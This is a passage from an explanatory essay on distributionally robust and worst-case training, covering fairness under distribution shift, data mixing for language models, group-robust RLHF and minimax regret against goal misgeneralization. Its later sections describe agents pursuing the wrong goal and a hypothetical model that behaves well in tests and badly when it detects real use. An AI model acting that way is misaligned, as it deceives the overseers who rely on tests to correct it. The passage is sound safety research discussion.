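| Balanced, with a second misleading mark | 64.7% | 55.5% | 9 points |
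| Balanced, but the label also affects colour | 67.2% | 0.0% | 55 points |

In the second row, balancing improved both fairness and robustness, much as the practical claim predicts. In the third, each image also had a green cross in one of two corners, and balancing the colours did not remove the link between the cross's position and the label. In the fourth, one colour never occurred with one of the two labels in training. The model apparently learned this as a rule and misclassified every test image that broke it.

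Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues prove that balancing succeeds if two conditions hold. First, among examples with the same label, the features that should determine the answer are unrelated to the attribute. Second, those features contain everything in the input that helps predict the label in the balanced data. Tasks where the label causes the input, such as recognizing a digit, generally meet both conditions if there is only one spurious attribute, but tasks where the input causes the label usually don't.

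For example, suppose that whether readers find a product review helpful depends on its quality and on a hidden factor linked to the attribute. Among helpful reviews, those with an unfavourable attribute must on average be better written to compensate. Balancing by label and attribute builds this pattern into the whole dataset, so quality and attribute become related when they weren't before. If the developer then adds a penalty that makes predictions independent of the attribute, the model has to discard some information about quality. In an experiment with Amazon reviews, the penalty worked better on the original data than on the balanced data, so two remedies that help separately can interfere with each other.

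On CelebA's hair-colour task, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4% and halved the equalized-odds gap from 24 points to 12.5. Training on the unbalanced data with a fairness penalty nearly eliminated the gap, reducing it to 0.1 points, but worst-group accuracy was 14.6%. A model that misses most blond people of both sexes would produce figures like these, so this looks like an extreme case of levelling down. (Worst-group accuracy also varied a lot between runs.)

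### One predictor for many populations

Importance weighting needs a new set of weights for every new population. Multicalibration, a fairness condition, offers a way around this for some purposes. In the form used here, a predictor $\tilde p$ is multicalibrated if

$$\big|\mathbb E[c(X)\,(Y-\tilde p(X))]\big|\le\alpha$$

for every function $c$ in a chosen collection. If $c$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, a small $\alpha$ means that predictions for the group aren't too high or too low on average, provided the group isn't tiny. A training algorithm repeatedly searches the collection for a function that violates the condition and corrects the predictions accordingly. (This is the weaker of two versions, also called multiaccuracy.)

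Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, noticed that $c$ can also be a set of importance weights. Suppose half the people in a survey are young and half are old, and 10% of the young and 50% of the old die within some period. A predictor that gives everyone a 30% risk is right on average. In a population that is 20% young, though, the true death rate is 42%, so the prediction is 12 points too low. The weights for that population are 0.4 for the young and 1.6 for the old. Using them as $c$ gives

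$$0.5\times0.4\times(0.1-0.3)+0.5\times1.6\times(0.5-0.3)=0.12.$$

The check on the survey data gives the exact error the predictor would make in the other population. If the collection contains the weights for many possible populations, a multicalibrated predictor gives accurate averages in all of them.

The general theorem compares this predictor with propensity weighting, which is importance weighting based on a fitted model of which population each person comes from. Let $w$ be the true weights and $v$ the fitted ones, with $v$ in the collection. Under covariate shift, the average prediction in the target population is $\mathbb E_{\mathrm{src}}[w\tilde p]$, and the propensity estimate of the average outcome is $\mathbb E_{\mathrm{src}}[vY]$. A short calculation shows how far apart they can be:

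$$\big|\mathbb E_{\mathrm{src}}[w\tilde p]-\mathbb E_{\mathrm{src}}[vY]\big|\le\big|\mathbb E_{\mathrm{src}}[(w-v)\tilde p]\big|+\big|\mathbb E_{\mathrm{src}}[v(\tilde p-Y)]\big|\le\mathbb E_{\mathrm{src}}|w-v|+\alpha.$$

The first term on the right is small if the fitted weights are good, and multicalibration limits the second to $\alpha$. So the predictor does nearly as well as propensity weighting, although the developer trained it without knowing the target population.

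Kim, Kern and colleagues tested this by predicting 15-year mortality. They trained on one US health survey, where the death rate was 27.7%, and estimated death rates in another, where the true rate was 17.6%. The table shows errors in percentage points.

| Group | No adjustment | Propensity weighting | Separate weights for the group | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
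| Everyone | 10.1 | 2.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| White | 18.6 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Black | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 75 or over | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Multicalibration improved the random forest (a combination of many decision trees) for all 12 groups examined except people aged 75 or over. Its single predictor also did about as well as separate propensity weights for each group.

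"Universal" means only that the guarantee covers every shift whose weights the collection can represent well. In a second test, on voting rates, a predictor corrected with decision trees did well on shifts that followed a decision tree but badly on shifts that followed a logistic model.

The theorem is one of the closer formal links between fairness and distribution shift, because narrowing a population to one group is itself a distribution shift. But it concerns average predictions, not error rates. If the lender's model gave every applicant their exact chance of repaying, it would be perfectly multicalibrated, but approving everyone above a cutoff could still produce the 12-point gap in true positive rates.

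Multicalibration itself can survive covariate shift, however. For any function $c$,

$$\mathbb E_{\mathrm{trg}}[c\,(Y-\tilde p)]=\mathbb E_{\mathrm{src}}[w\,c\,(Y-\tilde p)],$$

so the condition carries over to the new population if the developer's collection also includes the product $wc$. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a more general theorem about this kind of transfer. Other work extends Kim, Kern and colleagues' result to individual predictions and their uncertainty, as in *HappyMap* (2023), and to the effects of treatments, as in *Multi-CATE* (2024).

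### New clinics and hospitals

Real shifts are often more complex than the theorems assume. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognize skin conditions from photographs taken in two US states. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points in those states, but by as much as 12.86 points among patients from Colombia.

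To find out why, they tested separately whether the patients, the medical conditions and the images had changed, adjusting each test for the causes in their diagram. The Colombian patients were older, some medical conditions differed in frequency even among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed too. The shift therefore met none of the requirements for fairness to carry over.

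Their second model predicted whether patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units in the same hospital. In the general units, the model performed worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other age groups, but in the cardiac units it performed better for them than for the others.

They then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units:

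| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized-odds gap, cardiac units | 5 points | 16 points |
| Accuracy gap, general units | 7 points | 0.8 points |
| Accuracy gap, cardiac units | about 7 points | 11.4 points |

In the general units, the adjustment also reduced the equalized-odds gap almost to zero. A hospital that checked only those units would have thought the problem was solved, even though the adjustment had made the model less fair in the cardiac units. Causal feature selection wouldn't have helped, because no usable features remained under their diagram.

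Schrouff, Harris and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, and monitoring its fairness after deployment. Their tests need a small dataset from the new site, and a test that finds no change doesn't prove that nothing changed.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined this on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients by age, race and sex. For each task and grouping, they compared ordinary training with five alternatives, including group DRO. They measured fairness by the kind of error most likely to delay treatment, such as missing an enlarged heart.

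On X-rays from Boston, group DRO and a method that removes demographic information from the model's features could close the gaps with little loss of AUC, although earlier experiments on X-rays had been less encouraging. But making these models fairer sometimes made other things worse. In recognizing X-rays with no finding, for example, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration.

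Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere. In all 16 combinations of task and grouping, models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC at the new sites. Fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the new sites, and in three more the positive correlation was weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung with patients grouped by both sex and race.

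Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the training site can therefore be a poor way to find one that is fair at other sites. The models whose features contained less information about patients' demographics were often the fairest at new sites. This partly supports the practical claim, because a model that ignores a demographic shortcut should be less affected when that shortcut changes between hospitals. Although many models were tested, the evidence on race is limited because only one of the five other X-ray datasets records it.

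## Worst-case training for reward models and trained agents

The models in the earlier experiments classified pictures, patients and loan applicants, but the safety claim concerns systems that write text and take actions. Researchers have tried worst-case training on these systems too, starting with language models in 2019.

### Language models and rare topics

Extra training data can make a language model worse at the task its users care about. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews and got a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so a perplexity of 32 is equivalent to guessing among 32 equally likely words. Adding 4.5 million sentences of news to the training data raised the perplexity on reviews to 43.

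The groups in their method are ten topics, found by clustering the sentences. Training minimizes the loss under the worst mixture of topics in which no topic's weight exceeds $1/\alpha$ times its share of the data. Suppose $\alpha=0.2$ and there are only three topics, which make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, in order from highest loss to lowest. The first topic gets its maximum weight of 50%, the second gets the remaining 50%, and the third gets none.

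This lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half the increase that the news data had caused. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, a source that wasn't in the training data.

The method failed when Oren and colleagues protected the worst fifth of individual sentences instead of topics. Perplexity rose above 80, because the worst sentences can be garbled text. The method also needed a baseline, because news is less predictable than reviews and has a higher loss even under a good model. DRO on the raw loss therefore concentrated almost entirely on news. To correct for this, Oren and colleagues subtracted the loss of a simple model fitted to each topic, the kind of allowance Słowik and Bottou later recommended.

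### Choosing the mix of training data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to decide how much of each kind of text a language model should train on. Their groups are data sources. The Pile, a public dataset, has 22 of them, including Wikipedia, GitHub and a large collection of web pages. DoReMi has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mix by minimizing average loss.
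2. Train a second model of the same size with group DRO, minimizing the largest excess loss over the reference model, $\max_i\,[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})]$. Record the average weight of each source during training.
3. Discard the second model, and train a much larger one in the ordinary way on data mixed according to those weights.

With small models of 280 million parameters and a final model of 8 billion, average accuracy on five language tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points. The final model needed 75,000 training steps to match the accuracy that the default mix reached in 200,000. Its loss fell on all 22 sources, even though the share of arXiv papers dropped from 10.5% to 0.4% and the share of web pages rose from 11% to 61%.

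But the group DRO model, which DoReMi discards after training, did badly at the larger of two sizes. The table shows each model's loss on its worst source.

| Size | Ordinary training, default mix | Group DRO model | Ordinary training, DoReMi's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million parameters | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

At a billion parameters, the group DRO model did worse than the ordinary model on every source. The ordinary model was the reference, so its excess loss is zero by definition, and group DRO therefore did worse than the reference on its own objective. Xie and colleagues suspect this happened because group DRO reweights losses instead of resampling the data. DoReMi is evidence that worst-case training can find a useful mix of data, but only weak evidence that it produces a robust model.

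Xie and colleagues also suggest, citing Hashimoto and colleagues, that methods like theirs can reduce disparities between majority and minority subgroups, but their experiments didn't test this. DoReMi reweights whole domains, so a dialect that makes up 1% of the web pages still makes up 1% of them after DoReMi raises the weight of web pages. They did find that DoReMi reduced the compute needed for training, so Critch's point about commercial incentives applies here too.

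Later tests were less favourable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources and compared several methods with an equal mix. DoReMi had a lower average perplexity in three cases, by at most 0.4 points, and a higher one in the other three, by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points. No existing method beat the equal mix every time. (This comparison used average perplexity, which DoReMi doesn't directly minimize, but DoReMi's own selling point was better performance overall.)

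The weights may also not suit a different model. In *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), one set of DoReMi weights lowered perplexity by 2.6% compared with the Pile's default mix, and another set gave no improvement. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's weights fluctuated a lot during training and that finding them took over 87 times as much computation as its own method. All three works propose rivals to DoReMi, so the researchers had a reason to look for its weaknesses.

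### When the groups are people who disagree

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward. The usual assumption is that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

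where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards.

A single reward model averages raters' preferences. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group in which 90% prefer a long answer, and the rest belong to a group in which only 20% do. Overall, 76% prefer the long answer, so it gets the higher reward, and the language model learns to give it to everyone. More data wouldn't help, because the second group's choices aren't errors.

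Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on how far a model trained this way falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound is higher for groups with more distinctive preferences and for smaller groups. Their remedy is to sort the raters' choices into several reward models, one for each inferred group $u$, and then maximize the reward of the worst-off group:

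$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \Big\{\mathbb E[r_u(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, and the last term keeps it close to the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from which training started.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' demonstration with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and didn't much care about length, while the minority wanted short text and didn't care whether it was positive. With a single reward model, the language model wrote very positive text and ignored length. The researchers report that their method outperformed existing ones on GPT-2 and on a 7-billion-parameter model. But this disagreement was easy to resolve because a short, positive review satisfies both groups. If one group wants exactly what the other rejects, maximizing the minimum may mean giving each its preferred answer half the time.

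It's also hard to say which group is worst off. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward in one group doesn't change the predicted choices but makes that group look much better served. Someone has to pick a common zero point, because comparisons between responses can't determine it.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by using a loss that depends only on differences. They build on direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

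$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. With $\beta=1$, a model that doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other in effect predicts the person's choice with 80% confidence. Training minimizes the largest average loss of any group, so this is group DRO with comparisons as the data. On a dataset of opinions from different countries, Ramesh and colleagues report much better performance for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences in loss between groups.

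They also put the group's name in the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. That removes much of the conflict between groups, and the main remaining reason for worst-group training is that some groups have less data or are harder to learn about.

Some groups will have higher loss only because their members disagree. The lowest loss any model can reach is 0.67 for a group that splits 60 to 40 on every question, and 0.20 for one that splits 95 to 5. Group DRO would then concentrate on the more divided group even if the model already predicted that group's split perfectly, just as it can concentrate on older patients because more of them die. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. *MPO* (2025) adds that MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of computation because it needs several reward models, and that balancing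 competing objectives makes training unstable.

### Worst-case training after pretraining, in 2026

More recent work groups training data rather than people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by their current difficulty for the model. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) groups data by source, such as code and multilingual questions. At each step, its method scores each source by its recent loss, plus a bonus if it hasn't been sampled lately, and draws a batch from the source with the highest score. The worst source changed an average of 20 to 41 times per thousand steps, depending on the type of training.

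The table compares this method with sampling every source equally.

| Training | Model | Lowest accuracy, equal sampling | Lowest accuracy, adaptive | Average, equal sampling | Average, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 28.5% | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| Example answers | Llama3.1-8B | 22.1% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| Preferences | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
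| Preferences | Llama3.2-3B | 73.8% | 77.4% | 81.1% | 81.9% |
| Rewards, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9% | 21.8% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
| Rewards, common sense | GLM4-9B | 77.9% | 84.9% | 84.1% | 87.7% |

The lowest accuracy rose in all six cases, and the average fell in three of them. The gains may be less certain than they look. In the last row, the lowest accuracies are exact multiples of 1/86, so the worst source probably had only 86 test questions, and a gain of seven points would be six more correct answers. Zang and colleagues ran three trials of preference training on Qwen, and the gain averaged 2.6 points.

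This is decent evidence that worst-case sampling evens out a language model's abilities with almost no extra overhead. It provides little evidence about safety, since none of the sources in these tests consisted of safety data. Outliers also remain a problem, according to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses DRO to train one model with several teacher models.

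These experiments don't show whether AI companies train their released models this way. DoReMi had authors at Google DeepMind, and *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) compares its own method with DoReMi and other methods, but neither fact shows that a company used DoReMi to train a product.

### The coin at the end of the level

Spurious correlations can also affect what an agent appears to aim for. In the video game CoinRun, an agent moves through a level full of enemies and obstacles, and its only reward comes from collecting a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. In test levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

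This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. "Collect the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, much as the background and the bird's shape usually indicated the same label in Waterbirds. However, a classifier that relies on the background only gives a wrong answer, while an agent with the wrong goal can take a whole series of effective actions towards it.

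A simple score can make a failure look like partial success. In a similar test, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the trained agent ran straight past coins that weren't in its way.

More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. But the developer already knew to vary the coin's position. When nobody knows which feature the agent has mistaken for the goal, the training method has to find situations that distinguish the two.

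### How regret differs from loss

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a worst-case method for doing this. Each possible environment, such as a maze with the cheese in a particular place, plays the part of a group. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected reward, or return, of an agent $\pi$ in environment $\theta$. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible agent there:

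$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Within one environment, minimizing regret is the same as maximizing return, because the best achievable return is constant. Across environments, the one with the highest regret may not be the one with the lowest return. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. We can compare a mouse that always goes to that corner with one that looks for the cheese.

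| Return | Goes to the corner | Looks for the cheese | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lowest return** | 0 | 0 | |
| **Largest regret** | 1 | 0 | |

Maximizing the lowest return doesn't favour either mouse, because both get nothing when the cheese is out of reach. Minimizing the largest regret selects the mouse that looks for the cheese. Maximizing average return also favours that mouse, but if the cheese is away from its usual place in only one maze in a thousand, the difference in average return is 0.001, which may be too small to affect training.

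Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents to maximize the lowest return. About 80% of the mazes stored by the search for bad environments were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes, and the agents didn't learn to handle even easy mazes. So plain DRO, with negative return as the loss, would be a poor safety method here. Regret solves this by subtracting a baseline from each environment's loss, as Oren and colleagues did for topics and Xie and colleagues did for data sources.

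The guarantee for minimax regret has a short proof. If the agent can see which environment it is in, some agent has zero regret everywhere, so the smallest possible value of the largest regret is zero. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every environment. For any distribution $\Lambda$ of environments,

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\Lambda}[G(\pi;\theta)]\ \le\ \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)\ \le\ \varepsilon,$$

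by the same argument about weighted averages that links group fairness to subpopulation shift. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that average-return training has no such guarantee. If the informative environments make up a fraction of at most $\varepsilon$ of training, an agent can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return and still pursue the wrong goal in use.

### Results in three mazes

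Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in the second, it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. In training, keys are usually scarce and chests plentiful, so collecting every key works well. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests scarce, so a mouse that still collects every key wastes time on keys it can't use.

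The share of informative levels in training ranged from 10% down to 1 in 100,000. Average-return training needed about 10% of levels to be informative in the first and third worlds and about 1% in the second. The two regret-based methods store 4,096 levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels to produce similar ones.

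In the first world, all the regret-based versions worked when 1% of the levels were informative, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was the best version, and it was very robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of informative levels. In the second world, average-return training did worse even after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in every level, which is feasible for mazes but not for most real tasks. The practical version instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. Suppose the mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero even though its true regret is large. In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than average-return training. This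 is worrying for safety because the estimate is most misleading when the agent has never behaved well.

Even some of the better agents had blind spots, meaning positions of the cheese that they handled badly. Still, this is the most direct support for the safety claim among the methods here, because the experiments measured whether agents pursued the intended goal. The support is for minimax regret, though, which has its own history. The objective goes back to Savage in 1951, and Dennis and colleagues turned it into a method of designing training environments in 2020. (Critch was one of those colleagues, in the same year that he rated robustness research so low.)

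### What worst-case training can't reach

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train the agent in the informative situations once the search finds them, and that the reward is reliable there. These assumptions match the two general requirements for DRO, that the uncertainty set include the dangerous situation and that the loss reflect the harm.

Reweighting can give rare situations more weight in training, but it can't add situations that are missing from the data. If a situation occurs once in a million episodes, a training run of 100,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of never including it. A method that protects every group making up at least 20% of the data can raise a situation's weight at most fivefold, so a one-in-a-million situation would still have a weight of only one in 200,000. Group DRO can put all its weight on a rare situation, but only if someone has already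 labelled it as a group, because the guarantee covers only mixtures of known groups.

A flawed reward violates the other requirement, and worst-case training may then do more harm than average-loss training. Suppose that on obscure medical questions, raters give a careful answer 0.7 and a confident but wrong answer 0.9. If such questions make up 0.1% of training, a model that answers carefully loses only 0.0002 in average reward and may never change. But its regret on these questions, measured by the raters' scores, is 0.2. Training that searches for high regret would prioritize these questions until the model gave the wrong answers.

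Using several reward models could help. If a second group of raters recognizes the error and scores the wrong answer 0.1, maximizing the lowest reward favours the careful answer. A method designed to treat groups fairly would then also protect against mistakes in the reward. But if the wrong answer fools every group, all the reward models will contain the same mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare situations instead of trusting the reward.

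A model that can tell tests from real use violates the first requirement, and no choice of group weights can fix this. Suppose two models behave identically in every training situation, but one behaves badly when some clue indicates that the situation is real. Their losses are equal in every training group, and therefore also under every mixture of groups and in the worst case. The two models would score the same under DRO, minimax regret and average-loss training.

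### Searching for the rare cases

The best reply to this argument is that developers can search for rare cases instead of waiting for them. In one version of ACCEL, the random changes could move the cheese or alter the numbers of keys and chests. This prevented goal misgeneralization even when none of the original training levels were informative. The search only had to find levels where the agent did badly compared with the best possible return, so nobody had to specify which wrong goal to look for.

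Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect worst-case training to work better as AI improves, because a more capable system should also be better at finding or inventing situations in which an agent fails. If they're right, worst-case training has an advantage over methods that would stop working on more capable agents. They also cite Ngo and colleagues (2024), who warn that making agents more competent in new situations without correcting their goals could make outcomes worse.

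The search still depends on what it can change. When ACCEL could move the walls and the mouse's starting point but not the cheese, it couldn't create the informative levels itself. The successful version didn't require anyone to name the wrong goal, but it did require letting the search move the cheese. For an agent that works with people, money and computer systems, it is much harder to list everything that might matter.

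Search could also expose a model that behaves well only in tests, if the search can produce a test that the model mistakes for real use. The maze experiments don't show whether this is feasible, because the training and test mazes had the same format and gave the agent no sign of which was which. A more capable search would produce more convincing tests, but it isn't obvious whether search would improve faster than agents' ability to detect tests.

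Abdel Sadek and colleagues say developers may need a different approach if every situation available before deployment is uninformative. They point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help, though asking carries some penalty. Such an agent must recognize that the dangerous case is unfamiliar, but it doesn't need to have trained on it.
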